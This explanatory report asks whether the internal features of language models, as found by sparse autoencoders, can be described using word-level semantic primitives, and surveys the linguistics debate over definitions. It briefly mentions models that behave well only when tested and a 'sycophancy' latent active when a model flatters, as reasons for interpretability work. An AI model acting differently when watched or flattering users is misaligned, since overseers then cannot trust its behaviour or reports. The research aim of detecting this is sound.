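# Can the features of AI models be described in word-level atoms of meaning?

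## What model features are and what describing them in atoms would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To turn its input into a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody chose in advance. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they represent. Much of this research produces inventories of *features*, which are properties that a model represents internally, and gives each one a short description in ordinary language, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

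Some linguists and philosophers once hoped to build the meanings of all words from a small, fixed set of simple meanings. The features of AI models might be described in the same way. If so, a person who knew the simple meanings could in principle understand a description of anything a model represents, however strange. If not, it matters whether the failure is in naming a feature, describing it or breaking it into simpler meanings, because these are different tasks.

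People who oversee AI systems care about this because behavioural tests can miss a model that behaves well only when tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to study a model's internals. An overseer who reads descriptions instead of the numbers is assuming that whatever the descriptions leave out is harmless.

### Activations, directions and superposition

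A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. A list of three numbers defines a point in ordinary space and an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 512 numbers does the same in 512 dimensions, so an activation is a vector, with a length and a direction.

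The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and when several features are present, their vectors add. The best-known example, cited in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), uses vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen".

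The simplest directions to inspect are the neurons, which are the single positions on the list. Each neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, which means that one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

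Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, training kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network could store extra features in overlapping directions, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons that respond to several unrelated features can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

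### The sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing what to look for. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate, much simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token and is usually zero.

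Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. Their version, in slightly simplified notation, has an encoder that turns the activation x into strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in x. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. The learned constant cᵢ shifts the result, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector b:

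x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over very many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second grows with the total strength in use, and λ sets its weight. The second term includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise reduce the term by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without using fewer directions.

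As a toy example, suppose each activation consists of three numbers and the dictionary has four latents, with the directions below. Let wᵢ be latent i's direction divided by three, and let all the constants be zero.

| Latent | Direction | Strength on (2, 2, 2) | Strength on (3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "bridges" | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.67 |
| 2, "lawsuits" | (1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3, "cooking" | (−1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
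| 4, "Korean" | (−1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A token about bridges and nothing else has the activation (2, 2, 2). The encoder gives latent 1 a strength of 2 and the other latents negative values, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder then returns exactly (2, 2, 2). With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2 × 1.73, or about 0.35. A dictionary made of the three coordinate axes would also rebuild the activation exactly, but it would need three latents at strength 2, for a loss of 0.6. The second term of the loss therefore pushes training towards directions that can rebuild an activation on their own.

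A token about a lawsuit over a bridge might have "bridges" at 2 and "lawsuits" at 1, so the arrows add up to (3, 1, 1). The encoder computes 1.67 and 0.33, which are both too low, and the decoder returns roughly (2, 1.33, 1.33). This kind of error is called interference. Training adjusts a real SAE's weights and constants to keep such errors small. Real SAEs are also much larger than this example. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

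The loss has no term for words or human understanding. The names in the table are only labels, and so is any name on a real latent until someone checks it.

It is also useful to distinguish "latent" from "feature", which the literature often does not do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and components of circuits among the things researchers call features. A feature is a property that the model itself represents. A latent comes from one training run of one SAE and is a candidate for such a feature, though it may be a poor one.

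The definition of "feature" can settle the question of atoms too early. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, yet they apply "feature" to representations of *human-interpretable* concepts. That usage makes a feature that people cannot understand impossible by definition. This report uses "feature" for representations of any concept, whether or not people can understand it, because that leaves the question open.

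### How a latent gets its label

A *label* is a short description in words that a person or language model gives a latent, based on two kinds of evidence.

To find the texts that activate a latent most, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record how strongly the latent activates on each token, and read the passages where it is strongest. For latent 34M/31164353 of Claude 3 Sonnet, those passages include a remark about a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, a comparison of another bridge's colour to the Golden Gate's, and a plan to see the bridge before sunset, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" follows easily. But Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have only one if the reader looks only at the strongest examples, so they sampled across the whole range of activation strengths.

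The other kind of evidence is the set of tokens that the latent promotes. Multiplying the latent's direction by the model's output weights gives a number for each token in the vocabulary, which measures how much the latent, when active, raises or lowers that token's score as the next token. For latent A/1/3450 in the small model, the promoted tokens are mostly Arabic characters and fragments of them. The latent is also active on Arabic script, so the two kinds of evidence agree. The calculation is close to exact in a model with one layer. In deeper models, later layers transform the latent's contribution. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the direction alone therefore does not determine the latent's effect on the output.

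Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so in *automated interpretability* a language model reads the examples and writes the labels. Researchers then score how well each label predicts the latent's activity on new text. Whether a person or a model writes it, a label is a guess that the latent tracks a single concept, and some latents provide little basis for that guess. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how a latent can have a precise role in steering attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens, without matching any recognisable token at either end of that movement.

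### Naming, description and decomposition

A latent's label is not enough to show that people can put its feature into words. Even if they can, the claim that simpler meanings add up to the feature needs its own support.

*Naming* is the claim that every feature can be given a name. This is almost trivially true, because an identifier like "A/1/3450" counts as a name. It identifies the model, the training run and the latent, and anyone with the files can look it up.

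*Description* is the claim that a finite text can convey the feature to someone who lacks the lookup table. "Convey" needs a testable meaning, for instance that a reader can judge from the text alone whether new passages will activate the latent. Otherwise a printout of the direction's 512 numbers would count as a description because it is finite, and describing a feature would be as easy as naming it.

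*Decomposition* is the claim that such a text can be built from a fixed set of *semantic primitives*, meanings that have no definition of their own and from which the others are made. The set must be fixed beforehand. Otherwise, one could add any word that the existing primitives can't express, and the claim could never be shown false.

One latent in the small model shows the difference between having a name and having a description. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary computer data with 64 ordinary characters, and the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had three latents for it. One preferred letters and one preferred digits. The third, A/1/1544, followed no obvious rule, so it had a name but no description. Then the researchers noticed that it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They checked its other top examples and found that it was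 responding to base64 strings that encode ASCII text, meaning plain keyboard characters. A reader with a decoder could apply that description to new strings.

Whether the description can be decomposed depends on which primitive meanings are allowed. A few dozen everyday meanings, such as "someone", "do", "big" and "before", are not enough, because base64 uses a table that pairs 64 particular characters with 64 numbers, and those meanings provide no way to distinguish a "g" from an "h". If letters and numerals are added to the primitives, a definition is probably possible, though it might take a page.

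In this case a feature that had a name also turned out to have a description, but that may not always happen. As a control, the same researchers trained an SAE on a copy of their model with its weights randomly shuffled. Each of its latents had an index number, but the researchers could make little sense of them, apart from those that responded to a single token. Failing to find a description does not prove that there is none, though, and A/1/1544 itself looked hopeless at first glance. The same problem applies to any claim that a feature is beyond description.

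A missing word is a much smaller obstacle. A meaning is *lexicalized* if some human language expresses it with a single established word, as English does with "bridge". As far as anyone knows, no language has such a word for "base64 string that encodes ASCII text", but the phrase expresses the meaning well enough.

The SAE decomposes activations into latents, but it does not decompose the latents into word-level atoms of meaning. Templeton and colleagues imagine one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", which together would be enough to specify New York City. The sum of the two latents would then represent a city that has no latent of its own. The SAE's loss function does not settle whether "large non-capital city" is itself made of "large", "city" and other atoms.

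### Cause, effect and content

A label can also be correct but incomplete if it describes only what activates a latent or only what the latent does. Latent A/0/341 in the small model is most active on the word "the" in mathematical prose, and it promotes the nouns that tend to come next, such as "denominator". A labeller might write "'the' in mathematics" after seeing only the activating texts, or "mathematical nouns" after seeing only the promoted tokens. The effect also helps explain why the latent responds to words like "special" and "this", since noun phrases follow those too.

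Some features can't be described by a list of the tokens they promote. Hoang and colleagues contrast features tied to stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, with features that support an operation. In one of their tasks, the model sees a sequence of random words, then part of the sequence again, and must predict the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with this copying promotes "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next. Only a description like "repeat what followed earlier" fits its effect across prompts.

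A further question is what the feature *represents*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the internal signal that carries it, and its content, the condition in the world that it stands for. A latent's direction is at best a vehicle. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) sorts most theories of what determines content by two principles. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which is roughly what activates it. The other is that a state represents whatever the system uses it for. Researchers appeal to the second principle when they rely on *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. According to Chalmers, it is widely held that neither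 principle is enough alone, because the first handles abstract concepts such as democracy poorly and the second often leaves several contents equally possible. So two people could agree on everything that activates a latent and everything it causes, and still disagree about the right label.

Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent labelled "sycophancy" that is active when the model flatters. Chalmers points out that a system, like a person, can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent may reflect a trait of the model rather than a thought about flattery. Other latents may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as being unsure. Because one English noun can label any of these, the label doesn't show which kind of latent it is. A definition of "sycophancy" in simpler words, of the sort philosophers once sought for "bachelor",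 would analyse the concept but leave open whether the model has that concept or merely flatters.

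## Defining 'bachelor', 'kill' and 'red': the dispute over word definitions

Philosophers and linguists often discuss "bachelor" because it seems easy to define as "an unmarried man". In *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, Katz and Fodor (1963) used the word to show how a dictionary could break meanings down into "atomic concepts". Fodor then changed his mind and spent much of his later career arguing that almost no word has a definition.

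### Markers and distinguishers

Katz and Fodor wanted dictionary entries explicit enough for a mechanical procedure to work out what a sentence means. Ordinary entries are not. Nothing in them explains why "fresh paint" makes sense and "silent paint" does not. In the new format, each sense of a word has *semantic markers*, which record what the sense shares systematically with the rest of the vocabulary, and usually a *distinguisher*, which records whatever is peculiar to it. The entry for "bachelor" is a tree, and reading down each of its four paths gives one sense:

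| Sense | Markers | Distinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried man | (Human), (Male) | [who has never married] |
| Knight | (Human), (Male), (Young) | [knight serving under the standard of another knight] |
| Graduate | (Human) | [who has the first or lowest academic degree] |
| Seal | (Animal), (Male), (Young) | [fur seal when without a mate during the breeding time] |

Katz and Fodor first put "young" in the knight's distinguisher. Then they noticed that English speakers do not take "The old bachelor finally died" to be about a knight. Their rules could use only markers to rule out a sense, so they turned "young" into a marker, which clashes with "old". This rules out the knight and the seal, leaving the man and the graduate. Markers also relate one word to another. Replacing (Male) with (Female) turns the entry for the unmarried man into "spinster", "bull" into "cow" and "uncle" into "aunt".

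But even in their showcase example, Katz and Fodor reduce only the part about being human and male to atoms. They leave "who has never married", which most people would call the interesting half of the definition, in one piece as a distinguisher, and they say that a semantic theory offers "no general account" of what a distinguisher contains.

Bolinger (1965), in *The Atomization of Meaning*, attacked the distinction between markers and distinguishers. If "the old bachelor" justifies a marker (Young), then "the phocine bachelor" justifies a marker (Phocine), which means "seal-like", and "the hairless bachelor" justifies (Hirsute), since fur seals have fur. With enough ingenuity, a reader can turn everything in the distinguishers into markers this way, until the markers contain whatever anyone knows about knights, degrees and seals.

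Katz and Fodor had themselves supplied evidence that such examples never run out. They held that almost any fact about the world can settle the meaning of some ambiguous sentence, and they tested this with a party game. One player named any fact, however obscure, and the others tried to build a sentence that the fact would disambiguate. They found the game dull but "surprisingly convincing", and concluded that a theory of meaning has to leave general knowledge out. Bolinger's examples suggest that their own markers bring general knowledge back in. They defended the markers on grounds of economy, saying that a theory should keep adding them only while each one adds enough precision to justify the complication. This rule gives a finite list, but it fits poorly with Katz's analogy between his theory and physical atomism, which Begley traces through the whole of his career, because the number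 of chemical elements does not depend on how much precision a chemist wants.

### "Bachelors are unmarried"

Quine had already raised a more general version of this problem. If "bachelor" means "unmarried man", then "Bachelors are unmarried" is *analytic*, or true because of what its words mean. "Aldo's uncle is a bachelor" is *synthetic*, because its truth also depends on Aldo's uncle. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine looked for a way to sort sentences into these two classes, but kept arriving at circular explanations. One could define analytic sentences as those whose truth depends on synonyms, and synonyms as phrases that can replace each other without making a true sentence false. But "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass that test in most sentences, as far as anyone knows, even though they differ in meaning. Requiring the two phrases to apply to the same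 things *necessarily* would exclude them, but Quine thought that explaining this kind of necessity meant appealing to analyticity again.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, Quine accepted that people share intuitions about which sentences are true by meaning. He denied that these intuitions add up to a scientifically respectable criterion. Hard cases are easy to find. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed to handle inferences between words with *meaning postulates*, rules that link two words without taking either of them apart:

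∀x (bachelor(x) → ¬married(x))

Carnap's postulate means that anything that is a bachelor is not married. A linguist could write a similar postulate to infer "Kim is not a man" from "Kim is pregnant". Some people working in Carnap's tradition objected that this inference rests on biology and has no place in a theory of meaning. Carnap took postulates to express the intentions of whoever writes them, which does little to settle whether the inference belongs in such a theory.

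Still, "bachelor" seems to differ from "water". Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and many people use the word without knowing this, but nobody could discover that some bachelors are married. *In Defense of Definitions* (Pitt 1999) adds that Katz used later work in linguistics to weaken Quine's argument, and that Quine conceded the point. Pitt is an ally of Katz, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that philosophers never fully vindicated the distinction.

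"Bachelor" may also be an unusual example. In *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970), Putnam agreed that it has an explicit definition but thought that the overwhelming majority of general names have none. Even when a word does have a definition, Quine's argument implies that someone who breaks the word into simpler meanings has no general way to check that the result is only its meaning and doesn't include something that everybody happens to believe.

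### "Kill" and "cause to die"

Verbs looked more promising than nouns, because many of them seem to fit one pattern. To melt a glass is to cause it to melt, and to kill someone is to cause them to die. In 1970 Fodor gave three reasons for not deriving "kill" from "cause to die". The best-known is that the two expressions take dates differently. It is fine to say "John caused Bill to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday", but odd to say "John killed Bill on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday". The longer expression describes two events, a stabbing and a death, and each can have its own date. "Kill" seems to allow only one date. If "kill" simply meant "cause to die", both sentences should be equally good.

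Fodor's other two reasons also depend on swapping the verb for the phrase. In "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue", either man could have done the swallowing, but in "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue", it has to be John. And "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so" is acceptable English, but "John killed Mary, and it surprised me that she did so" is not. If "kill" contained "die", "did so" ought to be able to refer back to it.

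In *Lexical decomposition in modern syntactic theory*, Harley answers these arguments by proposing that "kill" contains the *state* of being dead, not the event of dying, so "make dead" is a better paraphrase than "cause to die". "Kill" also has only one tense, which allows only one date, whereas "cause to die" has two clauses, each with its own tense. Phrases with "make" and a state also behave like "kill" in Fodor's other tests. In "Mary made John sick by eating too much", only Mary can have overeaten, even though John is more likely to have done so. Nor can one say "John made Mary happy, and it surprised me that she did so".

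The facts about dates are also less firm than Fodor thought. Martin (2018), in *Time in probabilistic causation*, asked English speakers about a man who accidentally shoots his dog on December 23. They rejected "He eventually killed him on December 25" as a continuation, but accepted "This gunshot eventually killed him on December 25". French speakers made the same distinction.

Martin also revisits Katz's story of a gunsmith who repairs a sheriff's gun badly. The gun jams two days later in a gunfight, and the sheriff dies. Katz thought it false that the gunsmith killed the sheriff, although the bad repair helped to cause the death. Yet people find it more acceptable to say that the gunsmith *ended up* killing him. Martin concludes that hearers normally infer direct causation from "kill", but that it is not part of the word's meaning. If so, some of the difference between "kill" and "cause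 to die" comes from how people use the words.

Fodor's 1970 argument therefore counts against one English paraphrase of "kill", but it does not show that the verb has no parts. There is some evidence that verbs like it do have parts. "John opened the door again" can mean that John had opened the door before, or only that the door had been open before, even if it was built open and nobody had ever opened it. On the second reading, "again" applies to the door's being open and not to John's action, which is hard to explain if "open" has no inner structure for "again" to modify.

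Other languages often show the structure in the words themselves. Japanese has *ag-ar-u* for "rise" and *ag-e-ru* for "raise", which share a root and differ in the middle. Harley says that Japanese has hundreds of such pairs, as does Hiaki, an indigenous language of Mexico and Arizona. Persian has only about 80 to 100 simple verbs and builds the rest from separate words. Its verb for "spread" is "wide becoming" when something spreads by itself and "wide making" when someone spreads it. English idioms also fit the pattern. A house can *give* someone the creeps and a person can *have* the creeps, but nobody *possesses* the creeps, as one would expect if "give" contains "cause to have".

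Evidence from children's learning may support the same view. Stringer (2012) reports that children as young as two years and ten months use verbs in the right sentence patterns when an experimenter varies components of the verbs' meaning, and infers that they acquire the concepts piece by piece. This inference is weaker than the grammatical evidence because a child could also learn facts one at a time about a concept that has no parts.

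This evidence supports a short list of templates, such as CAUSE, BECOME and HAVE, that many verbs share. Each template still needs a root, such as "open", "wide" or "dead". Harley says the grammatical evidence does not support breaking up the roots, and considers Fodor's case against doing so "unassailable". In the teaching handout *Fodor & decomposition*, Harley (2004) locates the real problem in the templates. If CAUSE does not mean what "cause" means, as the examples with dates suggest, its meaning still has to be explained. Harley even agrees with Fodor about "kill", while defending the analysis of "melt". These results only partly support building meanings from a fixed stock of words, because the part that comes from a fixed stock is small and its elements may not be words.

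### The rating experiments

People might understand words without using definitions, whatever linguists find in the grammar. Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) set out to test this in *Against Definitions*. They reasoned that if understanding "kill" involves recovering its definition, people in experiments should respond to sentences with "kill" as though those sentences had a more complex structure than they appear to have.

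In the experiment Pitt describes, people rate how closely "John" and "Mary" go together in "John killed Mary" and in "John hit Mary". If "kill" means "cause to die", the first sentence amounts to "John caused Mary to die", where "Mary" is the subject of "die" and has no direct grammatical link to "John". In "John hit Mary", the two names belong to the same clause. So if the definition is right, the pair should score lower with "killed" than with "hit".

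Fodor and colleagues first checked that such ratings reflect differences below the surface of a sentence. They used pairs like "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple". Eating relates John to an actual apple, while wanting one may not relate him to any particular apple, and the ratings differed accordingly. When they then compared verbs like "kill" with verbs like "hit", they detected no difference, which they took as evidence that people's minds do not contain the definitions.

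Pitt objects that the check used the wrong kind of sentence. Nobody thinks the difference between wanting and eating an apple comes from a definition hidden in a single verb. A method that detects one kind of hidden structure may miss another, so finding no difference for "kill" could mean either that it has no definition or that the ratings cannot detect one. But the researchers could not check the method on "kill" itself, because that would assume what they wanted to find out.

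In *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs in adults and children*, Gergely and Bever (1986) used three techniques to test whether the ratings track the distance between words in a sentence's structure. They found that the ratings do not track this distance but do change with other things, such as how concrete the people or objects are, how intensely they interact and how direct the causation is. This greatly weakens the 1980 result. In any case, the experiments could at best have shown that people do not unpack "kill" every time they hear it. The word's meaning may still have parts, just as a familiar face has features even when a person recognises it without going through them.

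### "Paint" and primitives that are not words

In a 1981 essay on innateness, Fodor argued that "to paint something" does not simply mean "to cover it with paint". If a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders with paint, the explosion has not painted them. Requiring that a person do the covering is not enough to fix the definition. Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, which is different from painting the ceiling as a decorator would. Adding that the person's main intention must be to cover the surface with paint also fails, because Michelangelo had that intention when he dipped his brush into the paint, and he was not painting his brush.

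Perhaps adding another condition would make the definition work. The argument against definitions is inductive, because it relies on the fact that clever people have tried for a long time to define ordinary words and have very rarely succeeded. Even a success would achieve little here, because the definition uses the noun "paint", the word most closely related to the one being defined.

How much the failure matters depends on the purpose of the definition. *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back* defends the rough definitions in ordinary dictionaries. A description can convey a word's meaning fairly well without having exactly the same meaning. If a German speaker who knows little English reads, in German, that a "dog" is a canine pet, they learn something useful, even though stray dogs aren't pets. Defining the verb "paint" as "cover with paint" would be just as useful to someone learning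 English.

The linguist Ray Jackendoff gave a different reply. In his Conceptual Semantics, a verb's parts are elements of thought and not words of English, so a counterexample to an English paraphrase does not refute the analysis. A simplified version of his entry for "drink" looks like this:

CAUSE(x, GO(LIQUID, TO(IN(MOUTH OF x))))

Here x is whoever does the drinking. The capitals stand for categories and relations in the mind that Jackendoff takes to be innate and grounded in perception and movement. This avoids the problem with "paint", but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that he gives no clear policy for deciding what counts as a primitive. It also objects that perception and movement are not enough to separate "jog" from "run", since jogging involves leisure and a wish to keep fit. If the atoms are not word meanings, they are also harder to use for explaining things to people, because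 the English words that the capitals resemble only hint at what the atoms are.

James Pustejovsky's *generative lexicon* puts more into each word's entry, including knowledge that others would leave to an encyclopedia. The entry for "sandwich" records what a sandwich is made of, what kind of thing it is, what it is for and how it is made. This explains why "Mary finished the sandwich" normally means that she finished eating it. "Finish" needs an activity, and the entry supplies eating. An entry that records how bread is made likewise explains why "fresh" means recently baked in "fresh bread" but not in "fresh air".

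Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1998 that words need no such entries. On their view, the lexicon only has to record that "dog" refers to dogs. When a phrase means more than its words seem to supply, they attribute the extra meaning to the structure of the phrase. For instance, "John wants an apple" means that John wants to *have* an apple, but that does not make "want" a complex word. Rich entries can also predict meanings that a sentence doesn't have. Cars are for driving, yet "Mary finished the car" does not normally mean that Mary finished driving it. Pustejovsky is surely right that people use what they know about sandwiches to understand the sentence about the sandwich. But this again raises Quine's question of whether that knowledge is part of the meaning of "sandwich" or just something people know about lunch.

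### What is left of "red"

"Max is a bachelor" implies that Max is a man, and taking "man" away from "bachelor" leaves "unmarried". "The sky is blue" implies that the sky is coloured, but Fodor and colleagues pointed out in 1980 that "coloured" can't be taken away from "blue" in the same way. The remainder would have to be a property that makes a coloured thing blue without simply being blueness under another name. English has no word for such a property, and it is hard to imagine what the word would mean. Fodor made the same argument about "red" in his 1998 book *Concepts*. Defining "red" as "coloured and something else" requires this leftover part, called the *residuum*. The fact that any two vectors have a difference doesn't guarantee that any two word meanings do.

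Pitt answers that "blue" can have a structured meaning without having a definition. He borrows the logician W. E. Johnson's 1921 distinction between *determinables* such as "coloured" and *determinates* such as "blue". Being blue is a way of being coloured, not a matter of being coloured plus having some independent property. So the meaning of "blue" contains "coloured", which explains the inference from "blue" to "coloured", but it has no other component to list. Pitt sees something similar even in words that do have definitions. A polygon is a closed rectilinear plane figure, and it is more natural to call it a kind of plane figure than a kind of rectilinear thing. A list of properties joined by "and" does not capture that difference.

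This is a good reply to someone who thinks that words have no structure, but it gives much less support to the idea that every meaning can be built from a small stock of elements. Katz gave each colour its own distinguisher, a mark that separates it from the other colours but has no content, so the mark for blue doesn't specify what blue looks like. One could identify blue things by the wavelengths of light they reflect, but children learn the word without knowing anything about wavelengths. Each new colour needs another distinguisher, so the stock of undefinable elements grows about as fast as the colour vocabulary.

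### Typical birds and pet fish

All sides in these disputes assume that a word either applies to a thing or doesn't. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games and ball games have in common that makes them all games. He found no single feature, only overlapping similarities, like the build, eyes and walk that members of a family share in different combinations. A word whose uses are linked only by this *family resemblance* would have no definition like "unmarried man".

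In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than an ostrich, and a car a better example of a vehicle than a rowboat, which is in turn a much better example than an elevator. They also recognise a carrot as a vegetable more readily than they do a pumpkin. A definition that a thing either meets or fails to meet does not predict these differences.

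But typicality does not rule out definitions either. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know what makes a number odd. So one example can be easier to recognize as a member of a category than another without meeting the conditions for membership any better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rosch's results mean that a theory of concepts has to be compatible with typicality, but they do not show that a concept *is* its typical example. Typicality also does not count against decomposition as such. Describing the typical bird with a list of features, some of which matter more than others, still breaks a concept into parts.

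Fodor also attacked this softer kind of decomposition, arguing that concepts combine but typical examples often do not. If a typical pet is a cat and a typical fish is a trout, we can't work out from those examples that a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Longer phrases may have no typical example at all. There are typical cities, but hardly a typical American city on the East Coast just a little south of Tennessee. Gleitman, Connolly and Armstrong (2012) reply that this should surprise nobody, because people usually add a word like "pet" when they are not talking about typical fish. That explains why the typical example changes, but not how people work out the new one from the two words, which was Fodor's question.

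### Translating into Markerese

In "General Semantics" (1970), the philosopher David Lewis argued that even if every word had a correct analysis into markers, these analyses would not be a theory of meaning. He called the language of markers "Markerese" and compared an analysis to a translation into Latin. Someone who doesn't understand Latin can learn the Latin translation of an English sentence and still have no idea what would make the sentence true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this objection as one reason why linguists eventually abandoned Katz's markers. A more technical reason was that markers, unlike meaning postulates, could not express the symmetry of a word like "sibling" (if Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's).

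Katz instead required theories of meaning to predict the facts about meaning that ordinary speakers recognise, for instance that "male father" is redundant. An analysis of "father" that contains "male" predicts this, whether or not it mentions truth. *On Markerese* similarly describes the markers' purpose as representing the senses of expressions so that linguists can explain how those senses are related.

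Pitt also distinguishes between attaching words to things and limiting how words can attach to them. A definition only sets limits. It guarantees that "bachelor" applies to whatever "unmarried" and "man" both apply to, but another theory is needed to explain how those words connect to the world.

This seems a fair defence of Katz, but accepting it means accepting Lewis's main point that something besides definitions has to connect the primitives to the world. Theories built around truth have the same problem. In the style of theory Donald Davidson proposed, the rule for "man" is that it applies to a thing if and only if that thing is a man, and someone who doesn't know the word couldn't learn it from this rule.

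There is clinical evidence that knowing how words relate to other words and knowing what to apply them to are different abilities, since some patients lose only the first and others only the second. However good a list of primitives is, definitions built from it are useful only to a reader who already understands those primitives in some other way.

### Decomposition, atomism and holism

Three positions have survived these arguments. Defenders of *decomposition* still hold that most word meanings have parts, though few of them now look for an English phrase that matches each word exactly. Gergely and Bever, like Pitt, hold that a word's meaning can have structure even if the word has no definition. Harley's templates analyse part of a word's meaning and leave a root unanalysed. The most ambitious programme is Anna Wierzbicka's, which paraphrases words using about sixty simple meanings that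 are supposed to have an expression in every language.

*Holism* is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to the rest of the language. Fodor and Lepore argued in 1992 that Quine had left only two options, holism and atomism. If no line separates the truths that fix a word's meaning from all the other truths about what it refers to, then either all of these truths help fix the meaning, as holism holds, or none do, as atomism holds. Holism makes learning hard to explain, because a child would apparently need the whole language to grasp its first word.

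Many philosophers therefore prefer a compromise, *molecularism*, on which only some relations between words matter. This requires a way to say which ones, and Quine argued that there isn't one. Fodor saw a kind of holism nearly everywhere. *Review of Concepts* (Stainton and Viger, 2000) describes how he made the same complaint about definitions, typical examples and theories that identify concepts with bodies of belief, namely that they all imply a person must have certain other concepts in order to have a given one.

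Fodor's own view was *atomism*, on which the concept a word expresses has no internal structure. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, explains that in Fodor's version a concept gets its content entirely from lawful connections between the mind and the world. Roughly, a thought is about dogs because of how it depends on dogs, whatever the thinker believes about them. Atomism doesn't require words to have definitions, so the difficulty of defining "paint" or "red" is not a problem for it. "Bachelor" is harder for atomism to explain, because it does seem to have a definition.

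In 1975 Fodor used meaning postulates to link "bachelor" to "unmarried". Horsey (2001), in *If Josef kills Leon, is Leon dead?*, reports that Fodor later gave them up because he could see no principled way to tell them apart from ordinary knowledge, and argues that this was a mistake. Fodor then tried to treat the link as a necessary fact about bachelors themselves, like the fact that water is H₂O. But bachelors have no hidden nature for science to discover, and people learn that bachelors are unmarried when they learn the word.

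Atomism also makes it hard to explain where concepts come from, because nobody can build a concept that has no parts out of concepts they already have. Fodor concluded that these concepts are innate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* calls him a staunch defender of such views. Few people have accepted that conclusion. But an atomist can still agree that definitions help learners. Someone who has never come across the word "bachelor" can learn from "unmarried man" whom to apply it to, whether or not the phrase gives the parts of its meaning.

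## Wierzbicka's 65 universal word meanings, tested with language models

An analysis of "kill" that contains the element CAUSE is hard to test if CAUSE does not mean quite what the English word "cause" means. The *Natural Semantic Metalanguage* (NSM), a theory that Anna Wierzbicka developed with Cliff Goddard, uses only the meanings of ordinary words, such as "know", "do" and "because", as its atoms. Every language is supposed to have a way of expressing these meanings, so any speaker can read an analysis and judge whether it is right.

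### How the list grew to 65

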